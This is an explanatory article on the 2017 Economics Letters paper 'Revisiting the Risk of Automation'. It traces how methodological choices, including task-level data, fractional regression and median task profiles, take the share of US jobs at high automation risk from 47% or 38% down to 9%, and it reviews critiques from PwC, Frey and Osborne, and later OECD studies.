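# "Revisiting the Risk of Automation" (Arntz, Gregory and Zierahn, 2017): how the share of US jobs at high risk fell from 38% to 9%

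## The 47% estimate and the objection to it

*Revisiting the Risk of Automation* (2017) is a four-page article in the journal Economics Letters by Melanie Arntz, Terry Gregory and Ulrich Zierahn (now Zierahn-Weilage), economists who worked together at ZEW, a research institute in Mannheim. They wrote it in response to estimates that up to half of all jobs in Western industrialised countries are at risk of automation within 10 to 20 years. They calculate that the share of US jobs at high risk drops from 38% to 9% when the estimate accounts for people in the same occupation doing different tasks.

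An occupation is a category of work that covers many workers, such as bookkeeping clerk. A job is one worker's position, including the tasks they do, and a task is a single activity, such as selling, presenting or filling in forms. Automatability is a score from 0% to 100% for how technically feasible it is for machines to do a job. A job that scores 70% or above counts as high-risk. The score does not predict job losses.

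### How Frey and Osborne arrived at 47%

Most of the high estimates derive from one paper, *The Future of Employment*, by Frey and Osborne of Oxford University. They released it as a working paper in 2013 and published the journal version in 2017.

Labour economists had mostly assumed that computers replace routine tasks, meaning tasks that follow explicit rules. Frey and Osborne thought that machine learning and mobile robotics had removed this limit. Given enough data, they argued, engineers could already automate almost any task that did not run into one of three "engineering bottlenecks":

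- Perception and manipulation. Robots had trouble identifying objects in a cluttered space, handling irregular ones, and recovering from mistakes such as dropping something. A private home is therefore harder for a robot than a warehouse.
- Creative intelligence. A program can produce novelty easily enough. The obstacle, in their view, is to state what makes a new idea valuable clearly enough to write it into code.
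- Social intelligence. Negotiating, persuading and caring for people depend on reading emotions in real time and responding sensibly, and on a stock of common sense that people find hard to spell out.

These were judgements about the technology of 2013, and the rest of the method turns them into numbers.

Frey and Osborne took their descriptions of work from the 2010 version of O\*NET, a US government database of the typical tasks and requirements of each occupation. They merged its 903 occupations into the categories for which employment figures exist and dropped those without data, which left 702 occupations covering about 97% of US employment.

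Frey and Osborne then worked with a group of machine learning researchers to label 70 of the 702 occupations by hand, choosing only those they felt most sure about. They labelled each occupation 1 for automatable or 0 for not by asking, "Can the tasks of this job be sufficiently specified ..." An occupation got a 1 only if the group considered all its tasks automatable, after allowing for the possibility of simplifying some of them.

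To estimate the risk for the other 632 occupations, Frey and Osborne picked nine O\*NET attributes to represent the bottlenecks. Finger dexterity, manual dexterity and work in cramped spaces represent perception and manipulation. Originality and knowledge of fine arts represent creativity. Social perceptiveness, negotiation, persuasion, and assisting and caring for others represent social intelligence. For most of these attributes, O\*NET gives the level that an occupation requires. For example, screwing in a light bulb takes a low level of manual dexterity, while open-heart surgery takes a high level.

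Each occupation is now a list of nine numbers, *x*. The algorithm learns from the 70 labelled cases a function *f*(*x*) and converts it into a probability that the label is 1:

P(label = 1) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*f*(*x*)))

When *f* is zero the probability is one half, and it approaches 1 as *f* grows. Frey and Osborne used a Gaussian process classifier, which does not require *f* to be a linear combination of the nine attributes. For example, originality can matter a lot in one kind of occupation and hardly at all in another.

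Frey and Osborne tested the classifier by training it on half of the labelled occupations and predicting the other half, over a hundred random splits. On a measure where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing, it reached 0.894, against 0.827 for a linear model. The nine attributes therefore track the experts' opinions. The test doesn't show whether those opinions were right, because there was no record of actual automation to compare them with. A report for the German labour ministry, *Übertragung der Studie von Frey/Osborne (2013) auf Deutschland* (Bonin, Gregory and Zierahn, 2015), interprets the classifier's score for an occupation as the probability that the experts would have called that occupation automatable, which seems the most careful reading.

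The algorithm could also override the experts' labels. Osborne and Frey (2018) recall in *Automation and the future of work* that the experts had labelled waiters and waitresses as not automatable, but the algorithm classified them as automatable because their work resembled that of other occupations with high scores.

Frey and Osborne's last step was to add up 2010 employment in all occupations with a probability above 0.7, which came to 47% of the US total. Another 19% fell between 0.3 and 0.7, and 33% fell below 0.3. The high-risk group included most workers in transport and logistics and in office and administrative support, as well as production workers and many workers in services and sales.

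The 47% refers to jobs in occupations that Frey and Osborne wrote could be automated "over some unspecified number of years, perhaps a decade or two". They left out wages, the price of machines, regulation and public resistance, and said that they were not estimating how many jobs firms would automate. In 2018 Osborne and Frey repeated that the study "wasn't even a prediction". That is a fair description of the method, but some of the original wording did suggest a prediction. They called the jobs "at risk" and suggested reading the probabilities as a rough timeline, with high-scoring occupations automated first. Bonin and colleagues thought that this language helped explain why people in the public debate mistook a technical possibility for a coming loss of employment.

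### Tasks, not occupations

Frey and Osborne gave every worker in an occupation the same score. Several other researchers applied this occupation-based approach to their own countries by attaching the US scores to occupations there. *The Risk of Automation for Jobs in OECD Countries* (Arntz, Gregory and Zierahn, 2016) sets out the objection to this approach in full. Machines take over tasks, and an occupation consists of many tasks, some of which may be hard to automate even when the occupation has a high score. The tasks also differ between workers in the same occupation.

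The point about bundles applies mainly to the 632 occupations that were not labelled by hand, because their scores came from nine general attributes and nobody went through their task lists. It has less force against the 70 hand labels, since an occupation got a 1 only if all its tasks were automatable. Brandes and Wattenhofer (2016), in *Opening the Frey/Osborne Black Box*, asked whether a score of 87% means that each task is 87% automatable or that 87% of the tasks are fully automatable and the rest not at all. They spread each occupation's score over its O\*NET tasks, under the rule that similar tasks should get similar values, and then predicted each occupation's score from the tasks of the others. For more than half of the occupations, the result was within 20 percentage points of the original, but compensation and benefits managers went from 96% to about 9%. After reading the task list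 for those managers, Brandes and Wattenhofer preferred their own figure.

Their exercise still treats all compensation managers as if they did the same work, because O\*NET describes occupations, not individual workers. Testing the claim about differences between workers requires a survey of individuals, which Autor and Handel (2013) used in *Putting Tasks to the Test*. They asked US workers how much of the day they spent on short, repetitive tasks, on physical work and on supervising others, how often they solved problems that took at least half an hour, and whether they dealt with customers, suppliers or trainees face to face. Their main sample included 1,333 workers.

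Workers' occupations only partly predicted the tasks they reported. Across the measures, the correlation between detailed occupation and reported tasks ran from 0.60 to 0.79. Squaring these figures shows that occupation accounted for roughly 36% to 62% of the variation, which leaves 38% to 64% among people in the same occupation. Some of that remainder must be noise from imprecise answers, but the sample had only a handful of workers per occupation, which makes occupation look more informative than it is. Earnings are better evidence that the differences are real, because pure noise would not help to predict them. Autor and Handel found that a worker's own tasks did, even after they took account of the typical tasks of the occupation.

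Using the same survey, Arntz and colleagues found that only 24% of bookkeeping, accounting and auditing clerks do their job with neither group work nor face-to-face contact, although Frey and Osborne's score for the occupation is 98%. For retail salespersons, the score is 92% and the corresponding share is just 4%. These figures show that interactive work is common in occupations near the top of the ranking, but not that the interaction is essential to the job. A clerk may talk to colleagues mainly because the paperwork requires it, and if software took over the paperwork, the clerk might no longer need to talk to them.

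Frey and Osborne acknowledged in 2013 that they "do not capture any within-occupation variation", though in 2018 they argued that such variation is probably minor. Even large variation would not by itself lower the total. Some bookkeeping clerks will be safer than their occupation's score suggests, but some workers in low-scoring occupations will be more exposed than theirs suggests, so the net effect has to be estimated.

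Spitz-Oener (2006), in *Technical change, job tasks, and rising educational demands*, found that West German occupations required more complex skills than they had in 1979, with the largest changes in the occupations that computerised fastest. Changes in the content of occupations accounted for about 36% of the recent rise in the educational level of employment. Part of the adjustment to computers therefore happened within occupations, as people came to do different work under the same job title. Arntz and colleagues cite her for the stronger claim that most of the adjustment took this form, but the 36% does not measure that directly because it is a share of the rise in education levels.

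Spitz-Oener's finding, unlike Autor and Handel's, concerns whether a high score leads to a lost job. Workers who can move to new tasks may keep their jobs, but the score doesn't change, because it rates the tasks people do today. In its abstract, "Revisiting the Risk of Automation" mentions both objections, the neglect of different tasks within occupations and of "the adaptability of jobs in the digital transformation", but attributes the fall from 38% to 9% only to accounting for the range of tasks.

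### From Germany to the OECD to the United States

The 9% estimate had already appeared in April 2015, in the report for the German ministry that Gregory and Zierahn wrote with Holger Bonin, then head of ZEW's labour market department. They first applied the occupation-based approach to Germany and found 42% of workers in high-risk occupations. Another team used the same US scores and got 59% for Germany, so even this simple transfer depended a lot on choices about how to match US occupations to German ones.

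They then tried what they called a task-based transfer. They used data from PIAAC, the OECD's Survey of Adult Skills, in which individual workers report what they do at work. They estimated how Frey and Osborne's scores relate to the tasks of US workers and used this relationship to predict a new score for each job. The high-risk share was 12% in Germany and 9% in the United States.

The method needed high-scoring and low-scoring jobs to differ clearly in their tasks, but Bonin and colleagues report that the tasks differed only to a limited extent. They concluded from this that many people in occupations rated high-risk do the same hard-to-automate tasks as people in occupations rated low-risk. They may be right, but the survey's questions may also be too general to capture whatever made the experts call one occupation automatable and another not.

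In 2016 Arntz joined Gregory and Zierahn to extend the approach to 21 countries in the OECD paper. They estimated that, on average, 9% of jobs in these countries were at high risk.

| Share of workers at high risk | Countries |
|---|---|
| 6% | Estonia, Korea |
| 7% | Belgium, Finland, Japan, Poland, Sweden |
| 8% | Ireland |
| 9% | Canada, Denmark, France, United States |
| 10% | Czech Republic, Italy, Netherlands, Norway, United Kingdom |
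| 11% | Slovak Republic |
| 12% | Austria, Germany, Spain |

Arntz and colleagues applied the relationship between tasks and scores in the US data to every country, assuming that workers with the same tasks face the same automatability everywhere. The differences in the table therefore come from what workers in each country reported about themselves and their work. Education explained more of these differences than the mix of industries and occupations, which explained little. Austrians did less automatable work than Americans with the same schooling, but Austria had more workers with low or medium qualifications, and that outweighed the advantage. Koreans also did less automatable work than Americans with the same schooling, and Korea's mix of qualifications lowered its risk further. The findings on education are tentative because education was itself one of the inputs the model used to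 predict the scores.

They suggested two further reasons for the gaps between countries. Fewer jobs are at high risk in countries where work involves more communication. Countries that already invest heavily in information technology also tend to have lower scores, perhaps because machines there have already taken over the easy tasks. If so, Korea's 6% would partly reflect past automation, and a high figure would mean unused potential for automation. Both explanations are tentative because they rest on simple correlations across 21 countries.

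To support the German result of 12%, Arntz and colleagues cited a survey in which 13% of German employees thought it likely or highly likely that machines would replace their job. The figures are close, but the survey measured what employees expected to happen, and elsewhere in the paper they insist that technical feasibility differs from actual job loss.

Before their 2017 article, Arntz and colleagues had already published the US figure of 9% twice, each time beside Frey and Osborne's 47%. This comparison was awkward because the two numbers came from different data as well as different methods. In the article, they instead compared 9% with 38%, an occupation-based figure for the US, and described the drop as "ceteris paribus", with everything else held equal.

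## How each job was given its own score

Both figures in that comparison come from one statistical model, which predicts how automatable a job is from what its holder reports about it. The steps, formulas and coefficients below are from the 2016 OECD paper, in which Arntz and colleagues describe the model in full.

### Several candidate scores for each worker

To estimate the model, Arntz, Gregory and Zierahn needed workers with both a list of tasks and an automatability score. They took the tasks from PIAAC and the scores from Frey and Osborne. The model can therefore show only which tasks and traits go with the occupations that Frey and Osborne scored highly, and it adds no new evidence about what machines can do.

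The first difficulty was matching each US worker in PIAAC to the right score. Frey and Osborne scored 702 occupations, but the PIAAC data gave a worker's occupation only as a two-digit code from ISCO, the international classification of occupations. ISCO has 43 groups at that level, or one for about every 16 of Frey and Osborne's occupations, so most workers had several candidate scores.

Bonin and colleagues, who faced the same problem in 2015, plotted the candidate scores for each group. The scores were mostly low for teachers, health professionals and chief executives, and mostly high for assemblers and accounting clerks. In many other groups, they ranged widely. The researchers hoped to learn from the clear groups which tasks go with high and low scores, and to use this to pick the most likely score for each worker in the unclear groups. They decided against averaging the candidate scores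 because that would be imprecise.

Each worker appears in the data once for every candidate score. A worker with three candidate scores becomes three rows with identical tasks and traits but different scores. Each of these rows starts with a weight of one third, so that the worker still counts as one person. Arntz and colleagues multiply this weight by the one supplied with the PIAAC data, which adjusts for how the survey drew its sample. They exclude members of the armed forces and anyone whose occupation is missing or has only a one-digit code.

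### From frequencies to shares of work time

PIAAC respondents report how often they do a task, not how long they spend on it. Arntz and colleagues converted "less than once a month" to 1/30, "less than once a week" to 1/7, and so on. They then divided each number by the worker's total across all tasks and treated the result as the share of work time spent on that task, assuming nobody does two tasks at once.

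A worker might sell every day (counted as 1), fill in forms less than once a week (1/7), present less than once a month (1/30) and do nothing else on the list. These values add up to about 1.18, so selling counts as 85% of the work time, forms as 12% and presenting as 3%.

These measures are rough because they ignore how long each task takes. Someone who sells for seven hours a day and fills in one form every evening would get equal shares for the two tasks. The measures can also overstate some frequencies more than others, because Bonin and colleagues chose the highest frequency compatible with each answer. "Less than once a week" counts as 1/7 but might mean twice a month, which is about half that, while "every day" can't be overstated in this way. Bonin and colleagues argue that their choice is harmless because they divide by the total afterwards, but that would be true only if it inflated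 every answer by the same factor.

### The regression and the reweighting

The regression relates the candidate scores to the workers' characteristics:

*y*ᵢⱼ = *β*₁*x*ᵢ₁ + *β*₂*x*ᵢ₂ + … + *β*ₙ*x*ᵢₙ + *ε*ᵢⱼ

Here *y*ᵢⱼ is the *j*-th candidate score of worker *i*, the *x*'s are that worker's tasks and traits, and *ε*ᵢⱼ is the error. Each coefficient *β* measures how strongly a task or trait goes with higher or lower scores.

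This equation could by itself predict scores below 0% or above 100%, so Arntz and colleagues used a fractional model, a type of regression that the econometricians Leslie Papke and Jeffrey Wooldridge proposed in 1996 for outcomes between 0 and 1. It passes the weighted sum of the *x*'s through an S-shaped curve that flattens out near 0 and 1. The OECD paper does not name the curve, so the illustrations below assume the usual choice, the logistic curve, which Frey and Osborne also used to turn *f* into a probability.

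The fitted model gives each worker a single prediction, *ŷ*ᵢ, because all of a worker's rows have the same tasks and traits. The next step compares this prediction with the candidates and gives more weight to those that lie close to it:

*w*ᵢⱼ = *φ*(*ŷ*ᵢ − *y*ᵢⱼ) / Σₖ *φ*(*ŷ*ᵢ − *y*ᵢₖ)

The function *φ* is the standard normal density, the bell curve, which is highest when the gap is zero. Dividing by the sum over all the worker's candidates makes the weights add up to one. Arntz and colleagues then reran the regression with the new weights, made new predictions and updated the weights, repeating these steps until the weights stopped changing.

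This is an expectation-maximization (EM) algorithm, a standard way to estimate a model when some data is missing. Here, the missing data is which candidate score belongs to which worker. Arntz and colleagues took the algorithm from a 1990 paper by the statistician Joseph Ibrahim, who developed it for missing explanatory variables. *Using the EM-algorithm for survival data with incomplete categorical covariates* calls it EM "by the method of weights". Arntz and colleagues state that it also works when the missing values are outcomes.

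Suppose a worker has the candidates 0.98, 0.55 and 0.10, and the model predicts 0.60. The middle candidate is clearly the closest, but under the formula as printed it gains very little:

| Candidate score | Starting weight | New weight, raw gaps | New weight, gaps divided by 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.98 | 0.333 | 0.331 | 0.140 |
| 0.55 | 0.333 | 0.355 | 0.823 |
| 0.10 | 0.333 | 0.314 | 0.037 |

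The standard normal density suits gaps measured in standard deviations, where 2 or 3 is large. Scores between 0 and 1 can differ by at most 1, and a candidate with that gap still gets 61% of the weight of a perfect match. Dividing the gaps by the typical size of the model's errors would fix this. The last column shows the effect with an error size of 0.2, chosen only for illustration.

Arntz and colleagues do not say whether they rescaled the gaps. If they did not, the reweighting had almost no effect, because fitting this kind of model to several equally weighted copies of a worker gives the same coefficients as fitting it to one copy with the average score. The result would be close to the averaging that Bonin and colleagues wanted to avoid.

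Bonin and colleagues found that the reweighting improved the matching only slightly, which they attributed to the similarity of tasks in high-scoring and low-scoring occupations. But with raw gaps, the improvement would have been small regardless of how similar the tasks were.

Even with sharper reweighting, there would be no direct evidence in the data that one accounting clerk is more automatable than another, because everyone in a two-digit group starts with the same candidate scores. The model relies mainly on differences between groups (teachers give more presentations than assemblers and have lower scores) and applies those patterns to people within a group.

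### What raises and lowers a score

The regression includes 25 measures of work-time shares and a separate question about how much people cooperate with others. It also includes gender, age, education, income, test results in literacy, numeracy and problem solving, and features of the job such as sector, firm size, computer use, and required education and experience.

| Task | Coefficient | Average share of work time | Coefficient × standard deviation |
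|---|---|---|---|
| Selling | +2.78 | 1.8% | +0.09 |
| Using fingers or hands | +1.09 | 6.8% | +0.07 |
| Exchanging information | +0.81 | 5.4% | +0.04 |
| Influencing people | −4.52 | 3.0% | −0.14 |
| Reading books | −4.67 | 0.8% | −0.09 |
| Presenting | −4.88 | 0.8% | −0.08 |
| Training others | −2.89 | 2.4% | −0.08 |
| Programming | −4.52 | 0.3% | −0.05 |
| Writing articles | −3.77 | 0.1% | −0.02 |

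Each coefficient changes the sum that goes into the S-shaped curve, so its effect on a job's score depends on where the score starts. The −4.88 for presenting is therefore not a marginal effect, and it does not mean that presenting lowers a score by 4.88 points. With a logistic curve, one extra percentage point of work time spent presenting lowers a score of 50% by about 1.2 points, but a score of 90% by only about 0.4 points.

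A task that hardly anyone does can also have a large coefficient. The last column therefore multiplies each coefficient by the task's standard deviation, which measures how much workers differ in the time they spend on it. After this adjustment, influencing people matters most among the tasks in the table, and writing articles hardly matters.

Some results are odd. Filling in forms (−0.81) and solving simple problems (−0.89) lower the score, although both sound routine. Negotiating has no clear effect, even though it was one of the nine attributes Frey and Osborne used to represent their bottlenecks. This may be partly because the coefficients are relative. The average shares of the 25 tasks add up to only 69%, so the rest of the work time must go to tasks the regression leaves out. A negative coefficient for forms then means that people who spend more time on forms, and less on those other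 tasks, tend to be in lower-scoring occupations.

Education has a larger effect than any single task. A high level of education lowers the sum by 0.50 compared with a low level, and a job that requires tertiary education lowers it by another 0.48. Together they would lower a job's score from 70% to about 47% with the same tasks. Whether such traits belong in a task-based estimate is disputed. Arntz and colleagues also re-estimated the US model without some variables, because not every country had collected all of them. Dropping the payment scheme or the problem-solving test made little difference, but dropping both the payment scheme and the required education changed the US results noticeably.

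Arntz, Gregory and Zierahn attribute their low figure mainly to interactive work. For example, most bookkeeping clerks and retail salespersons do group work or deal with people face to face, despite their occupations' high scores. This evidence comes from the Princeton Data Improvement Initiative (PDII), the survey that Autor and Handel used, rather than from PIAAC. The PDII has detailed occupation codes, which avoids the matching problem. But because the examples come from a different survey, they do not show what scores the model gave such workers.

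The coefficients only partly support this explanation. Influencing, training and presenting, which are all interactive, lower the score. But cooperating with others, the closest measure to group work, has a coefficient of −0.008 on a five-point scale, so going from never cooperating to cooperating all day barely changes the score. Spending more time selling raises the score, even though Arntz and colleagues think salespeople are hard to replace because they deal with customers face to face.

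### Why the article starts from 38%

Under the occupation-based approach, most US jobs in PIAAC had either a very high or a very low score. The model's scores lie closer to the middle, with half of US jobs at 35% or less and only 9% at or above the 70% threshold.

In the OECD paper, Arntz and colleagues compared this 9% with Frey and Osborne's 47% and concluded that ignoring how tasks vary within occupations apparently had "a huge impact". The differences in data and method could also have caused part of the gap.

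The article uses a baseline that removes most of these differences. Arntz, Gregory and Zierahn (2019) explain in *Digitalization and the Future of Work* that they took the median task profile of each occupation's workers from PIAAC and entered it into the model they had already estimated. This put 38% of US workers at high risk, compared with 9% when they used each worker's own tasks. The comparison is fairer because the survey and the coefficients stay the same, and the main change is whose tasks go into the model. Their description mentions only tasks, so it is unclear whether they also replaced education, income and the other traits with typical values.

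Arntz, Gregory and Zierahn attribute the fall from 47% to 38% to data and method, and the fall from 38% to 9% to looking at jobs instead of occupations. They therefore attribute 29 of the total fall of 38 percentage points to differences between workers in the same occupation.

*No need for automation angst but automation policies* (Arnold, Arntz and colleagues, 2018) describes the 38% as the result of applying Frey and Osborne's occupation-based approach, which could mean that the PIAAC workers were given Frey and Osborne's original scores. The 2019 description is more specific and fits the claim in the article's abstract that everything else was equal.

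Arntz and colleagues suggest that typical profiles produce so many more high-risk jobs because workers specialise in different "non-automatable niches" within their profession. For example, an occupation might have three workers whose jobs would each score 75% if they did only the common tasks. One spends a tenth of the time presenting, another programming and the third writing articles. With the coefficients above and a logistic curve, their jobs score 65%, 66% and 67%, so none is at high risk. But the median share of time spent on each special task is zero, because two of the three workers never do it. The typical profile therefore contains none of the three tasks, and the whole occupation scores 75%.

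In the example, using an average profile instead of a median one would keep a third of each special task and give the occupation a score of 66%, below the threshold. Arntz and colleagues conclude that "occupational means" represent the range of tasks poorly, but they tested medians. Zero medians are likely to be common, since Bonin and colleagues report a median share of zero for presenting, programming and writing articles among US workers as a whole. Some of the 29 points may come from how the median treats rare tasks, and a baseline with average profiles would have shown how many.

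Tasks vary a great deal within two-digit occupations. Bonin and colleagues found that, in the US data, the two-digit occupation accounts for 35% of the variation in long physical work, 23% in selling, 16% in presenting and 7% in influencing people. These shares are below the 36% to 62% implied by Autor and Handel's results. This is partly to be expected, because two-digit groups are broader and some of the variation within them is between the detailed occupations they contain.

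Arntz and colleagues also offer US automation potentials by occupation for download on ZEW's web page for the article. The data are convenient for researchers who know people's occupations but not their tasks, but using them this way again gives all workers in an occupation the same score.

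## How much of the fall is due to differences in tasks

Differences between workers in the same occupation may not fully explain the low figure of 9%. The fractional model can also move scores towards the middle even when everyone in an occupation does the same work, which reduces the number of jobs that score above 70%.

### Why scores move towards the middle

To fit a regression with a logistic curve, the computer looks for coefficients that satisfy one equation for each characteristic *k*:

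Σᵢ *x*ᵢₖ(*ŷ*ᵢ − *y*ᵢ) = 0

Here *y*ᵢ is the score entered into the model for worker *i*, and *ŷ*ᵢ is the model's prediction. The constant in the regression works like a characteristic that equals 1 for everyone. Its equation therefore reduces to Σ(*ŷ*ᵢ − *y*ᵢ) = 0, so the predictions have the same average as the original scores. *Model Comparison and Calibration Assessment* (2022) calls this the balance property. *The Balance Property* (2026) contains a general proof that covers the logistic curve but not most alternatives to it. If the data are weighted, the property holds for the weighted averages.

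The model in the OECD paper has a constant, so if its curve is logistic, the regression can change how widely the risk scores spread around their average but cannot lower the average itself.

In a hypothetical example, ten jobs are each the only one in their occupation, so jobs cannot differ within an occupation. Five have a score of 0.95 and five have a score of 0.05. The only input is whether the worker gives presentations, which only weakly predicts the score.

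| Jobs | Original scores | Predicted score |
|---|---|---|
| Five without presentations | 0.95, 0.95, 0.95, 0.05, 0.05 | 0.59 |
| Five with presentations | 0.95, 0.95, 0.05, 0.05, 0.05 | 0.41 |

The mean stays at 0.50, but the high-risk share drops from 50% to zero. A perfect predictor would have returned the original scores and left the share at 50%. The high-risk share therefore depends partly on how well the inputs predict the scores.

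The regression that Arntz and colleagues used has no indicator for each occupation, so it can't separate the effect of varied tasks from that of weak prediction. Indicators for every two-digit group would have kept each group's average risk at its original level, and any further spread would have come from differences between workers in the group. Without them, the predicted risk for a whole occupation can move towards the middle, even for workers whose tasks are typical of it.

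Weak prediction cannot explain the entire gap between 47% and 9%, because the average score fell too. Even if every job had the lowest score in its risk band, Frey and Osborne's average would be 0.47 × 0.7 + 0.19 × 0.3, or about 39%. Many jobs score far higher, so the true average must be well above the US average of 38% that Arntz and colleagues report. A regression that preserves the average cannot have caused this drop, which must come from matching the scores to broad occupational groups, from the survey's sample of workers or from the reweighting of candidate scores.

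The comparison in the 2017 article is less exposed to this criticism if both figures come from the same fitted model, as the 2019 account indicates. But the size of the drop is then puzzling, because replacing workers' scores with an average for their occupation normally brings scores closer together. With a mean score of 38%, that should usually leave fewer jobs above 70%, but here it left four times as many. The most likely explanation is that median profiles score higher than the workers they represent because they leave out rare tasks. If the 38% share of jobs at high risk instead came from Frey and Osborne's original scores, weak prediction could explain much of the drop.

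### PwC's rerun of the model

The consulting firm PwC reran the model on the same survey and found the pattern from the ten-job example. Its report, *Will robots steal our jobs?* (2017), appeared in March, seven months before the article, and responds to the OECD paper. PwC first reproduced the distribution of US scores using a fractional logit, which supports the assumption that the original curve was logistic. It then tried three different sets of inputs, and as prediction improved, the scores spread out towards the occupation-based distribution and the high-risk share rose. PwC concluded that the low share was "an artefact of their predictive model".

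PwC then used the reweighting only to match scores to workers, and built a separate algorithm to predict the scores. This put 38% of US jobs at high risk, along with 35% in Germany, 30% in the UK and 21% in Japan. PwC accepted that allowing for individual tasks lowers the share somewhat, but thought that Arntz and colleagues had greatly exaggerated the effect.

The 38% is an estimate by PwC, a consultancy, and is hard to check because PwC's technical annex does not name the final algorithm, list the inputs in each set or give the performance figures. Using better prediction as the standard is also a problem, because a perfect model would reproduce Frey and Osborne's scores and so find no differences between workers in the same occupation. Better prediction therefore brings the result closer to Frey and Osborne's whether or not they were right. PwC's tests are good evidence that the 9% depends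 on how well the model fits, but they do not show that 38% is closer to the truth.

PwC's figure also has nothing to do with two other figures of 38% in this literature:

- In the 2017 article, Arntz and colleagues give 38% as the share of US jobs at high risk under the occupation-based approach.
- PwC gives 38% as the share of US jobs at high risk according to its own algorithm, which uses the tasks and traits of individual workers.
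- In the OECD paper, 38% is the average automatability of US jobs.

PwC's estimate therefore does not confirm the article's starting point, even though the numbers match.

### A test with Austrian data

Lorenz, Stephany and Kluge (2023), in *The future of employment revisited*, tried to find out how much of the disagreement comes from tasks and how much from the model. In December 2017 and January 2018, they surveyed 21 machine learning experts and 14 representatives of Austrian companies about roughly 100 common occupations. For each occupation, respondents said whether algorithms or mobile robots would take over its characteristic tasks "to a significant degree within the next 10 years". Unlike Frey and Osborne's question, this one sets a deadline and does not require that machines could do the whole job.

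Lorenz and colleagues turned the answers into two kinds of score. For a yes/no model, they kept the 45 occupations on which at least 75% of respondents agreed, and coded each as 1 or 0. For a fractional model, they used the share of respondents who answered yes, which also scored the contested occupations. They fitted both models to German workers in PIAAC, because the German data have detailed occupation codes, and then predicted scores for 2,051 Austrian workers. The models' inputs were 40 tasks and a range of personal, job and firm characteristics.

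| Share of Austrian jobs at high risk | Median tasks of the occupation | Each worker's own tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Yes/no model | not reported | 45% |
| Fractional model | 20% | 12% |

The share falls by 25 points, from 45% to 20%, and then by 8 points to 12%. The 45% already uses each worker's own tasks, so the 25-point drop combines the change of model with the removal of individual differences in tasks. Changing only the model, with individual tasks throughout, lowers the share by 33 points, from 45% to 12%. The 8-point drop comes only from switching from median to individual tasks, since the 20% and the 12% both use the fractional model.

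The order of the steps matters because individual tasks might have a larger or smaller effect in the yes/no model. We would need the figure missing from the table to find out. The 8 points are also far fewer than the 29 in the article, although both studies used median tasks for the comparison. The Austrian study used different expert judgements and covered a different country, so it cannot show how large the US effect should have been.

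The 33 points also reflect differences in the models' outcomes and samples. Both models use the same logistic curve, but the yes/no model has a sample of 868 German workers and the fractional one has 1,658. The fractional model's inputs were less extreme. At least 70% of respondents said yes for only 18 of its roughly 100 occupations, whereas 16 of the 45 in the yes/no model had a value of 1.

Lorenz and colleagues also varied how much agreement they required. The yes/no model put 24% of jobs at high risk when they required a simple majority and 57% when they required 90% agreement, so leaving out the contested occupations more than doubled the share. This is also relevant to the original 47%, because Frey and Osborne's group labelled only clear cases too.

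For workers whose data were not used to fit the models, the fractional model's predictions had a correlation of 0.68 with the experts' scores, compared with just above 0.6 for the yes/no model. Lorenz and colleagues take this as a reason to prefer the lower shares, but it is only weak evidence for them because the two correlations refer to different outcomes. A model can reach a high correlation more easily when predicting smooth scores than when predicting ones and zeros.

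### Frey and Osborne's objections

Osborne and Frey replied to the 9% estimate in April 2018. Their main objection was that the model relies on sex, age, education and income, and so is not really based on tasks. They wrote that the model implies a female taxi driver with a PhD is less likely to lose her job to a self-driving car than a man who has driven a taxi for decades. In their view, low education and low pay tend to be common among people in automatable jobs but do not make the jobs automatable.

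The coefficients in the OECD paper partly support the objection, though not for every trait. With a logistic curve, being a woman lowers a score of 50% by less than one percentage point, while higher income lowers it by about 7 points. The model puts 44% of US workers with only lower secondary education at high risk, compared with 1% of those with a bachelor's degree. Some of that difference reflects their tasks, but the model also uses schooling directly to predict risk.

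PwC's model, which also includes education, rates 44% of UK jobs in wholesale and retail as high-risk, but only 17% in health and social work. PwC found the mix of tasks in the two sectors broadly similar, and attributes the difference mainly to job requirements, above all education.

Calling such estimates purely task-based is therefore misleading. But the personal traits probably don't explain why the estimate is so low. Extra inputs that improve prediction tend to spread the scores out, and in PwC's tests this raised the high-risk share.

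Nedelkoska and Quintini (2018) offer a more direct check in an OECD working paper, *Automation, skills use and training*. They started from the expert judgements on the 70 occupations and used tasks that correspond to Frey and Osborne's bottlenecks. They fitted their model to Canadian workers, whose survey data include four-digit occupation codes, and applied it to other countries. Osborne and Frey acknowledge that the model leaves out demographic variables.

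IZA World of Labor (2018) reports that 14% of jobs across 32 countries had a risk of automation above 70%, and a further 32% had a risk between 50% and 70%. In the United States, about 10% of jobs were at high risk. In *Who is at risk of automation?*, a master's thesis at Delft University of Technology, Temizel (2020) reworked the approach for 33 countries and again found 14% overall and 10% for the US.

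Osborne and Frey suggested that leaving out demographic variables might explain why the newer OECD figure, 14%, was higher than 9%. The US results give little support to this, as the two studies' US figures differ by only one point. The 14% figure covers a larger group of countries, including Slovakia, where the share was 33%.

The low US figure therefore does not depend on using sex, age or income as inputs. It could still result from a model that predicts poorly, because Nedelkoska and Quintini also used a logistic regression, with only a limited set of tasks. Temizel notes that they did not discuss how well their model performed. Their median job has a score of 48%, and lowering the threshold from 70% to 50% would have raised the share of jobs at high risk from 14% to 46%.

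In the Austrian study, Lorenz and colleagues argue that yes/no models produce large high-risk groups, but Nedelkoska and Quintini also worked from yes/no labels and found a small one. A likely reason is that they used only a few bottleneck tasks, which separate occupations less sharply than the 40 tasks and many personal and job characteristics in the Austrian study.

Osborne and Frey also doubted that tasks differ much within an occupation, arguing that a cashier or taxi driver does essentially the same job everywhere. They found it hard to believe that such differences could explain the gap between 14% and 47%, and asked the OECD to publish the distribution of risk within each occupation.

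In *Training, Automation, and Wages* (2024), Falck, Guo and colleagues published such distributions for more than 90,000 workers in 37 countries. They applied Nedelkoska and Quintini's coefficients to the tasks each worker reported. The average score was 46%, and the standard deviation within two-digit occupations was 16.7 percentage points. In countries with four-digit codes, it was 16.9 points within these narrower occupations, so the spread does not come from grouping different occupations together. Food preparation assistants had the highest average score, at 61%, but one in twenty of them scored as low as the average production or service manager.

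As in Autor and Handel's survey, the spread does not seem to be just reporting error, because workers with lower scores earned more than others in the same occupation, even after Falck and colleagues accounted for industry and country. Quintini (2019), presenting the OECD research in *Automation, Skills Use and Training*, attributed half of the differences between countries' average scores to people doing different tasks in the same occupation. The evidence is against Osborne and Frey on whether tasks vary, but it does not show that the variation would stop a machine from doing the work. For example, a self-service checkout could replace two cashiers even if one advises or trains colleagues more often than the other.

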